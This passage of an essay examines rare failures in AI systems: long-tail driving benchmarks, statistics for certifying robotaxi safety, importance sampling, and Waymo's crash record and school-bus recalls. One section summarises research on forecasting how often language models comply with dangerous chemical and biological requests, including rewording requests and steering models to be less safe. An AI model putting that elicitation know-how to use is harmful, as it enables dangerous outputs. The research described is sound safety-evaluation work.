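"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer earns one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

Birthdays are an extreme case because they can't be worked out from general rules. The right response to a strange road scene usually follows from rules such as not driving into people, so a driving model can often work it out without having seen that scene in training. The bound matters more for arbitrary local conventions, such as using a chair to reserve a parking space.

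### Rare objects in pictures

Training early image networks on common classes did little to improve their accuracy on rare ones. Van Horn and Perona found this for bird species in *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017), and also found that accuracy fell steeply as the number of training photographs shrank. ImageNet-LT, a 2019 benchmark, tests the same problem with a reduced version of ImageNet in which some classes have over a thousand training photographs and others only five.

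Vision-language models learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures and can recognise a class from a written description, without using ImageNet-LT's reduced training set. A class with only five photographs there may have thousands on the web, so a good score on the benchmark no longer shows that a model can handle things that are rare everywhere.

In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) tested these models on objects that are rare on real roads. Annotators searched 423,798 frames from 11 driving datasets for 90 kinds of object and scene. Each model ranked the test frames by how well they matched a description such as "pedestrian with sticks or crutches". The score, average precision, is 100% if every matching frame comes before all the others. If the only two matching frames come first and fourth, the score is the average of 1/1 and 2/4, or 75%.

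The best model without extra training averaged only 14.3% across the 90 classes. Training another model on SearchAD's examples raised its score from 9.1% to 12.1%. The next table combines scores from the eight text-search models with the counts of labelled objects in the public frames that Mostipak reports in *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*.

| Class | Labelled objects | Lowest score | Highest score |
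|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | about 125,000 | 22% | 61% |
| Firefighter | 32 | 0.03% | 42% |
| Donkey | 14 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Medical personnel | 6 | 0% | 7% |

The scoring exaggerates the effect of rarity. Suppose a model ranks eight wrong frames above all the right ones. It could still score 96% on a class with 1,000 matching frames, but at most 16% on a class with two. Scores for the rarest classes also depend heavily on single frames. In a smaller set of validation frames, three models ranked a picture of firefighters first and scored 100%, while another model scored 3%.

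An object's size in the image also affects the score. One model scored 13.5% on the largest third of objects and 1.5% on the smallest third, which matters because rare objects can be small and far away. The model with the largest image network scored 9.4%, well below the winner. The winner had a smaller network but used sharper images and kept track of where things were in them, so design seems to have mattered more than scale in this test.

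A car can brake for a large animal without naming it, so a poor ranking doesn't mean that the car would hit the donkey. The low scores matter more for companies that search their recordings for rare cases to train on.

### Rare driving scenes

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to rare scenes. Their dataset contains 4,021 short recordings from Waymo's cars of scenes such as cyclists losing control, flooded roads and animals in the way. To show how rare such scenes are, they searched 6.4 million miles of driving with automatic rules and AI models, which picked out 0.1% of the miles. People then rejected about 70% of those, leaving 0.03%. This procedure favours the kinds of scene that somebody thought to search for.

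A model receives the camera images up to a critical moment and predicts the car's path for the next five seconds. Raters have already given three possible paths a score out of 10, taking off two points for a danger, a traffic offence or a slow reaction, and one point for needless braking or inefficiency. A prediction close to one of these paths gets that path's score. Above about 25 mph, "close" means within one metre sideways and four metres lengthways after three seconds. The score falls as the prediction moves further away, but never below 4.

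Among the entries from 2025 that Xu and colleagues describe, the best scored 7.99. It reasoned in words before choosing a path, and its developers trained it using the benchmark's own score as the reward. Three entries built on the same language model, Qwen2.5, scored between 7.56 and 7.99, while a lightweight network with no language model scored 7.54. The entries differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of size, but using a large pretrained model did not guarantee a much better result.

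The minimum score of 4 makes these averages hard to interpret. A model could average 8 by choosing a decent path in every scene, or by choosing a perfect path in two-thirds of scenes and a terrible one in the rest. The dataset also has no ordinary scenes scored in the same way, so it can't show whether the gap between rare and ordinary scenes is closing. And because the model only predicts a path through a recording, it never has to recover from its own mistakes.

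Xu and colleagues show that the measure most driving studies report, average distance from the path the car actually took, is a poor guide to quality in these scenes. One entry was among the best by distance, but raters scored it well below most of the others. A model can therefore improve on this measure without responding better to rare events.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

SearchAD and Waymo's dataset both depend on a list of rare kinds. Without such a list, a model can do well on a broad label while missing one of its subtypes. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues point out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different, some solid and some only partly solid.

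Suppose a subtype makes up 5% of cancers, and a model detects 75% of those cases and 95% of all others. Its overall detection rate is 94%, so the average barely reflects the gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They looked for these differences by adding the missing subset labels, by auditing a model's errors for patterns, and by having an algorithm group similar images.

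Recent work suggests that these groups are still hard to find. Hospitals usually check a model by grouping patients by recorded attributes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that this misses failures caused by unrecorded differences in the image signal. Grouping images by the model's internal features can also miss these failures, because training teaches a network to ignore such differences. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) tries to find the groups when records are incomplete, so that methods such as group DRO can protect them.

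These studies don't compare models of different sizes, so they can't show whether scale helps. But they weaken any claim that a gap has closed, because a model could be equally accurate on every recorded group and still fail badly on a group nobody recorded.

### How low is low enough?

There is strong evidence that scale improves accuracy on rare facts, but weaker evidence that it improves performance in rare driving situations. Baniodeh and colleagues found that driving models trained with more compute failed less often in selected simulated scenes, but they did not report rare and common scenes separately. The best language models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones but still recall them much less reliably, so whether the gap is closing depends on which of these is measured. There is no comparable measurement for driving.

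None of this evidence shows that the remaining errors in rare cases are few enough for safety. American drivers have about one non-fatal injury crash per 2 million miles. If 0.03% of miles are rare in Waymo's sense, those 2 million miles include about 600 rare ones. A car that had one such crash every 600 rare miles would match the human rate even if it never crashed in ordinary traffic.

Waymo's whole dataset lasts about 12 hours, or 360 miles at 30 mph. The car in this example would have about a 55% chance of driving that far without injuring anyone, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence of safety. For fatal crashes, the equivalent distance is about 27,000 rare miles.

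In a convincing test, researchers would train models of several sizes on the same data and run each one through many thousands of rare driving scenes in which other road users react to it. They would need to know how often each kind of scene occurs on real roads to convert failures into expected harm per mile. They would also need to keep some kinds of scene out of training, because a model that handles the kinds its developers listed may still fail on others. If serious failures in the excluded scenes fell steeply with model size and dropped well below the human rate, that would be strong evidence that scaling can make models safe in rare cases.

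## Can the rate of rare failures be known before deployment?

Before a company lets a car carry the public without a driver, it needs to know how often the car will fail seriously, but its tests may have included no serious failures. Tests without failures put an upper limit on the failure rate, but for deaths that limit is too high to be useful without an enormous amount of testing. Engineers have therefore tried to learn more from each test, either by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in real driving or by extrapolating from mild events to severe ones.

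### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car's failures are independent and occur at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is e^(−λn). If λ were 3/n, that chance would be e^(−3), or about 5%, and any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After a million miles without a death, the bound is three deaths per million miles, about 275 times the rate for human drivers.

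*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n, the 95% upper bound after n miles without a death, equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass the test half the time.

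The 275 million miles also have to be free of deaths. Estimating a rate to within 20% requires observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, and showing that a car is safer than human drivers can take even longer.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no worse than human, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
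| Estimate a rate near the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than human is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, the chance is only 50%. If the car were just 5% better, the test would take 215 billion miles.

A much safer car needs far fewer miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. If it killed people at a fifth of the human rate, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing this. Waymo's fleet has driven over 200 million driverless miles and could reach that total, but only by driving those miles after deployment.

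The number of kinds of failure doesn't affect these distances. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion test miles would produce about 1,000 surprises. That is enough to estimate their overall rate to within about 6%, even though 99% of the kinds would still be unseen. It is therefore easier to measure the overall rate of rare failures than to find and fix each kind. But the rule doesn't account for how harmful each failure is, and it assumes that failures are independent, so it doesn't put a limit on how much damage one fault shared by thousands of cars could do.

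### Three objections to the mileage argument

Developers keep changing a car's software while they test it, so the test miles are split among different versions. If the hundred test cars got a new version every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles, and doing so without a death would only show that its death rate was below about 150 times the human rate. Adding the versions' miles together gives a bound on their average death rate. This bound is cautious for the latest version if every update made the car safer, but the average can be low even if one update made the car more dangerous. If anything, changing the software during testing means that Kalra and Paddock's distances are too short.

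Prior evidence, by contrast, can greatly reduce the amount of driving needed. Suppose engineers have studied a design and think there is a 90% chance that it will cause 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and a 10% chance that a hidden flaw will raise that to 5. After 50 million miles without a death, less than a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's distance, the probability of the flaw falls from 10% to 1% by Bayes' rule. If a sceptical regulator had started at 50%, the same record would leave the probability at 8%. The engineers and the regulator therefore have to agree on how strong the prior evidence is before it can save any driving, and they usually disagree about this when failures are rare.

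The most useful shortcut is to estimate the death rate from milder crashes. About 60 people are injured on American roads for each one killed, so comparing injury rates takes a small fraction of the driving needed to compare death rates. The estimate assumes that automated cars have the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers, which may not be true. A car that never speeds should have fewer deaths per injury, while one that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian when driving at full speed could have more. A car with half the human injury rate and twice as many deaths per injury would kill people at the same rate as human drivers.

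Kalra and Paddock also note that the benchmark set by human drivers changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design, so a test lasting centuries would compare the self-driving car with an outdated benchmark.

### How importance sampling works

Simulated miles are easy to generate, but most are as uneventful as real ones. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the test, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If a situation x has probability p(x) in ordinary traffic and q(x) in the test, each failure in it counts as p(x)/q(x) failures.

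Suppose the vehicle in front brakes violently on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes on 1% of those trips and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash per million trips. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, or 100 million ordinary trips. Now suppose the tester makes the vehicle in front brake violently on half of all trips. About 10,000 violent stops and 100 crashes then occur in 20,000 trips, a five-thousandth as many. To correct for the extra braking, the tester counts each crash as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one per million.

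But suppose the tester has missed a danger. On one trip in 100,000, a lorry sheds its load in front of the car, and the car crashes half the time. The true rate is now six crashes per million trips. The test still makes only violent braking more common, so in about 95% of tests of this size, no shed load causes a crash on a trip without violent braking. The estimate then stays near one per million, six times too low, and its calculated standard error is still about 10%, which wrongly suggests that it is accurate. In the other 5% of tests, such a crash gets a weight of about 2 and pushes the estimate to around 100 per million. The estimates therefore average to the true rate over many tests, even though almost every one of them is wrong.

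*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved that this kind of underestimate can go unnoticed. In its example, a quantity follows a standard normal distribution and causes a failure when it is very high or very low. If the limits are 4 and −3, the true failure probability is about 0.14%. A tester who knows only about the upper limit and draws samples centred on 4 will get an estimate of about 0.003%, which is 44 times too low. Taking more samples hardly helps, because only about one in 800 billion falls below −3.

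Arief and colleagues address this by training a classifier to draw a deliberately wide boundary around the dangerous region, then estimating the probability of everything inside it. This gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which is loose if the classifier is poor but still valid. The guarantee holds only if making a dangerous case more extreme in any variable keeps it dangerous. Road scenes often break this condition. For example, a car that crosses a junction faster may get out of the way in time.

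### Thousands of times fewer tests

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used a program to search for dangerous driving conditions. They simulated about 2 km of Californian motorway, with five surrounding cars trained to imitate recorded drivers. After each batch of runs, the program picked the runs where the car under test came closest to a collision, then shifted the other cars' positions, speeds and driving styles towards those in the picked runs. Over time, it boxed the car in and sped up the vehicles behind it by 20%. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, both for a lidar-based driving program and for one that also used camera images.

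The savings were far larger in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), by Feng, Sun and colleagues. They trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous move and otherwise to drive normally. To get around the curse of rarity, they discarded every moment when a crash was not realistically possible, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment.

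In ordinary simulated traffic on a two-lane motorway, one of the driving programs crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of 400 metres each. Among the trained vehicles, it crashed about once in 310 drives. After reweighting, the two rates agreed to within the precision of the test. Measuring the rate to within 30% took 190 million drives (47 million miles) in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 drives (23,000 miles) with the trained vehicles, about 2,100 times fewer. At a simulated German roundabout, the reduction was about 2,400-fold.

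In one version of the training, crashes became more and more common, which looked like progress, but the estimated crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues caught the error by comparing the estimate with the rate from plain simulation. Testers can't make that comparison when a car crashes too rarely for plain simulation to measure the rate.

### The traffic model decides the answer

Feng and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results of plain simulation. The estimates hold for real roads only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones, including in the rare moments that lead to crashes. O'Kelly and colleagues say the same about their own method, but add that an inaccurate traffic model can still help engineers find dangerous situations.

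Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, give an idea of how much the model matters. They trained a network to predict a vehicle's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, along with a standard deviation for the prediction. They then measured how far real vehicles departed from the predictions. If s is the size of a departure in predicted standard deviations, they found that

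P(departure > s) ≈ (1 + s/a)^(−1/|k|),

where a sets the scale and |k| sets how heavy the tail is. For large s, this falls like a Pareto tail with exponent 1/|k|. The formula fitted data on both human drivers and automated vehicles closely, with an average R² of about 0.97.

Chen and colleagues then simulated traffic in which the departures followed either this law or a normal distribution.

| Simulated vehicles | Crashes per million miles, normal distribution | Crashes per million miles, shifted power law | Real rate used for comparison |
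|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | 0, in 35.3 million miles | 3.1 | about 2 |
| Automated | significantly below the real rate | 1.3 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

By the 3/n rule, the zero in the first row implies a rate below about 0.09 crashes per million miles, less than a twentieth of the real rate. Importance sampling in that simulated traffic would have needed fewer miles to estimate the crash rate, but the estimate would still have been wrong.

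However, some of the normal distribution's failure comes from its width rather than its shape. When a is fixed at 5 and |k| is 0.21, the average for both kinds of vehicle, the power law puts 3.7% of departures beyond five predicted standard deviations, while a standard normal distribution puts fewer than one in a million there. But the power law's true standard deviation is about 2.2 times the predicted one, so the network must have been underestimating the spread. A normal distribution with the correct width would put 2.3% of departures beyond the same point. The heavier tail matters more further out. Beyond 20 predicted standard deviations, the power law still puts about one departure in 2,000, while even the wider normal distribution puts practically none.

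The law is also less uniform than the title suggests. When Chen and colleagues fitted both parameters freely, the tail exponent ranged from about 1.2 to 67 across datasets. A simulator can also match the total number of crashes without reproducing their causes. About 80% of the simulated motorway crashes were rear-end collisions, in line with real data, but random errors in acceleration poorly represent a driver who looks at a phone for three seconds. A better check would be to test whether the simulator also predicts crashes in cities and weather absent from the data used to build it.

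### An outside test of Autoware

In October 2026, a team at the University of Michigan applied these methods to Autoware, an open-source driving system, and reported the results in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One part of the test is like a driving exam and covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic or stopping for a pedestrian. Each skill has dozens of cases at different levels of risk, and the car fails a skill if it collides even once. The other part simulates whole trips in town traffic and uses importance sampling to estimate the car's crash rate. The simulation makes only one nearby vehicle more aggressive at a time, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the study.

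Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. On the other 8, its collision rate ranged from about 3% of runs, when turning left across traffic, to 79%, when a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk. In the traffic simulation it crashed about once every 330 miles, compared with about once every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. The simulated human traffic crashed at nearly the real rate, 2.93 times per million miles compared with 3.00.

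If anything, these results overstate Autoware's performance, because the team gave it the true position of everything around it and didn't test its ability to detect objects.

The traffic simulation also found faults that a fixed list of cases might miss. In one small roundabout, Autoware froze if another vehicle edged in at a particular relative position. The team reported the fault, and the developers fixed it. In another case, Autoware stopped in a junction to yield to a car that had a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic signals.

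The study shows that outsiders can test a driving system without knowing how it works, tell a bad one from an average human driver, and find specific faults. It is weaker evidence that they could certify a good one, because Autoware crashes so often that plain simulation could have estimated its crash rate to within 20% in about 32,000 miles. The rate is harder to estimate for a car that crashes less often than people do, because the estimate depends much more on rare behaviour in the traffic model.

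Access to the car's software is another obstacle. Although *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) presents the method as a black-box test, someone still has to connect the software to the simulator. Anyone can do that with Autoware, but a commercial car's maker would probably have to help. Liu and colleagues did test a Tesla on a track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. It passed all ten cases, five for each of two skills that Autoware had failed. If those ten were a random sample of such cases, the Tesla's failure rate on them could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

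### From near misses to crashes

Cars have many more near misses than crashes, and extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from one to the other. An engineer chooses a measure of danger X, such as how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and a high threshold u. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which X exceeds u approximately follows

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

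Here σ sets the scale, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a car needs to brake harder than 4 m/s² once every 1,000 miles, and crashes whenever it needs to brake harder than 10 m/s², roughly the most its tyres can deliver. Suppose also that σ is 1 m/s². The predicted crash rate then depends heavily on ξ.

| ξ | Share of hard stops that end in a crash | Miles per crash |
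|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.01% | 9.5 million |
| 0 | 0.25% | 400,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 52,000 |

When ξ is estimated from 100 hard stops, its standard error is about 0.1, so the data could be consistent with all three rows. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 10,000 hard stops, or 10 million miles. That is still much less driving than it would take to count fatal crashes, so the method can be worthwhile for a company with a large test fleet.

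The bigger weakness is the assumption that crashes are just extreme near misses. This is reasonable for crashes caused by following too closely. But a car that doesn't recognise a fallen motorcyclist may hit the first one it encounters, with no earlier hard stops to warn its engineers. Extrapolation works best for failures that also occur in milder forms, and many failures in the frequency tail have no milder form.

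### The same problem in language models

Developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and users then send it billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to predict failures that a small test would miss. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 100,000 attempts, so the team measured each query's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, called its elicitation probability. They then tried to predict the highest p in a much larger set of queries.

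The method converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. If the tail behaves as the theory suggests, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of queries, in which each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor.

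Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. With ten times as many queries, the exponent has moved from −6 to −4, a third of the way to zero. If each further tenfold increase moves it another third of the remaining way, the chance is 10^(−2.67), or about one in 460, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

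Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. Some misses were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

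These are useful forecasts for such a small test, but the setting was favourable. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test, while a real deployment can be a million times larger. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because they could calculate it directly, but a real model could give the same information in many different words. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real users who want harmful answers change their approach when one fails.

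The choice of queries matters a great deal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testing only one answer per query can also miss most of the requests that a model sometimes complies with. The model Phi-4 complied with 1% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 27% at least once when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request.

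Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and reweighted each answer by how likely the original was to give it. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it can miss a kind of harmful answer that the altered version rarely gives. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift computation to the partly written answers that seem most likely to turn harmful.

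Even a good method can fail when the probability is small enough. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in models with one to four layers. Some methods searched for inputs that would trigger the output, found none and gave an estimate of zero. Another method usually overestimated the probability. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps, much as a one-in-a-billion event can be nine one-in-ten events in a row. It was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, as they probably should in deciding whether to release a dangerous system, the method that usually overestimated could do better.

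Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a tester can run the model itself without simulating lorries and pedestrians. Instead of a traffic model, the tester needs the mix of queries that users will send, which developers can sample from past use as long as what users ask doesn't change.

### Forecasts that the road can check

Plain simulation can check a faster method only where failures are fairly common, and no simulation can check its own traffic model. Comparing a forecast published before deployment with the fleet's later record would settle whether the rate can be known in advance. The company or an outside tester would state how many crashes of each severity to expect per million miles, with a range, in a named operating domain. The forecast would also have to specify how software updates would be treated, or the forecaster could blame any error on a version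 that had since been replaced.

A forecast of injury crashes could be tested quickly. If the forecast were 0.2 per million miles and it were right, a fleet should have about 10 in 50 million miles, with only a 0.3% chance of 20 or more. A forecast of deaths would take longer to test. If the forecast were 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles and it were right, a fleet would have a 67% chance of driving 200 million miles without a death. At a rate of 1.1, about the current American rate, the chance would be 11%. A record of no deaths would be decent evidence for the forecast but not proof, since it would be only about six times as likely at the forecast rate as at the American rate.

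One success could also be luck, so the forecaster would need a record across many cities and companies. If the published ranges are meant to be right 90% of the time, about nine in ten should contain the true result. Forecasts for new cities would be the most informative, because the simulator was built without data on their traffic.

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes and rules that adapt as evidence comes in, and the 3/n rule can help pace them. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate implies about three expected deaths in the next n miles. Starting with few cars and expanding in steps therefore limits the harm from a bad forecast, at least for failures that affect one car at a time. Language model developers could similarly track the highest elicitation probability during live use, which Jones and colleagues suggest as a warning of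 how close a model is to failing.

The forecast should also include the share of failures that will be of kinds not seen in testing. If a company predicts 5% and the actual share is 50%, its simulator is missing much of the tail, even if the company predicted the total number of crashes correctly.

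## What the robotaxi record says about the tail

Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage, so a forecast can be checked against what happened on the road. Its cars injure people much less often than human drivers do, but they have kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after the company announced fixes. The tail looks lighter in the crash figures than in the recalls.

### Crashes in 271 million miles

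By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car) in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The counts below follow from Waymo's published figures.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
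|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 8 | 43 | −82% |

Three serious crashes are few enough for luck to matter, but not much. At 95% confidence, the true reduction is at least 85%.

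Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of the 183, were rear-end collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Human drivers are struck about as often as they strike someone else. If the driverless ratio holds for Waymo's 88 crashes, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind about as often as they hit other cars, and nearly all of the improvement comes from Waymo's cars rarely hitting the vehicle in front.

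Most of the remaining injuries therefore probably have little to do with rare situations that the software handles badly. This also makes the average injury rate a poor way to detect such situations, since a new fault that injured five people would raise it by less than 3%.

### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and traffic counts for the counties where it operates, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because human crash rates are generally higher in dense parts of a city. It also counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, this method gives a rate of one per 100 miles, which matches each driver's record, instead of one per 200.

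The comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault. It excludes crashes in which the Waymo car was legally parked or nothing touched it, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. It also leaves out harm without a crash, such as when stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance during the December 2025 power cut. Because remote staff help the cars, the figures reflect Waymo's whole operation, not just its driving model.

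Two features of the comparison favour Waymo. First, it raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Second, Waymo's cars often have no occupant who could be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that someone was injured in 14% of these, compared with 44% of the crashes in which the car had passengers.

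Neither feature explains most of the gap. If every Waymo crash had been as likely to injure someone as a crash with passengers aboard, Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, by Jang's figures. Removing the allowance for unreported crashes would lower the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.56. With both changes, Waymo's rate would still be 59% lower. Jang's data come partly from other companies and end in 2024, so this is only a rough check. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

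Robotaxis are new cars with modern safety equipment, while many human drivers have old ones, but this explains little of the difference in injury claims. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's rate of injury claims was 92% lower than that of human drivers overall and 90% lower than that of people driving recent models.

Research from outside the company also supports Waymo's findings. Jang cites a 2026 analysis by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that driverless Waymo cars were in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but it covers milder crashes too. Jang's own study compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another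 vehicle's path each made up a share of robotaxi crashes that was roughly half their share of human drivers' crashes, or less. One weakness is that a language model sorted the crashes using descriptions written by the companies, but Jang found that sorting errors could not plausibly explain the single-vehicle result.

The benchmark's largest gap is freeway driving. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so the figures don't measure how safe its cars are on freeways, where they have had some of their most worrying failures.

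### What the miles can show about deaths

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately but counts them in its serious-injury category, so the figures can include at most about three fatal crashes, regardless of fault. This limit doesn't cover crashes for which Waymo could not get the police report.

The fleet has nearly reached the 275 million miles at which a record with no deaths would show that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, but a record with even one death fails that test. At the American rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would bring about 3.2 deaths on average, with a 4% chance of none, 17% of one or fewer, and 37% of two or fewer. The national rate is only a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads and isn't a rate per vehicle involved. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths, and Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe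 Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* says the same of every company in the industry.

The milder crashes still provide useful evidence. About 5.7% of the human injury crashes in the benchmark were serious, compared with 1.6% of Waymo's. If Waymo's injury crashes had been as severe as those of human drivers, we would expect about ten to be serious, and the chance of three or fewer would be less than 1%. So far, the more severe the crash, the lower Waymo's rate has been relative to human drivers, although a low injury rate could in theory coexist with a few terrible crashes. It would be surprising if the pattern reversed for deaths.

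Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who started it, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause. It can't reveal fatal crashes that only a computer would cause, because the reconstructions all come from crashes between human drivers.

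### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove past a bus that was letting students off. The agency reasoned that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing before.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why it recalled 3,067 cars that December. The cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how they predicted what other road users would do, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on. The police issued 12 citations between September 25 and November 14. Waymo installed a fix on every car between November 5 and 17, and no car had hit anyone.

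The fault came from an update, as Koopman had warned could happen. The feature that made the cars move out of the way predated the update and had apparently not caused this problem until the update changed something else.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its fix made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. But after Waymo said it had updated the software, the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November and asked the company to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. Two more incidents followed on January 12 and 14, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route.

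In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether the company's fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Austin's schools had recorded 19 school bus violations and Atlanta's six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

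Waymo has mostly replied by pointing to its average safety record. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but should behave better around buses. In January, Peña said the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026).

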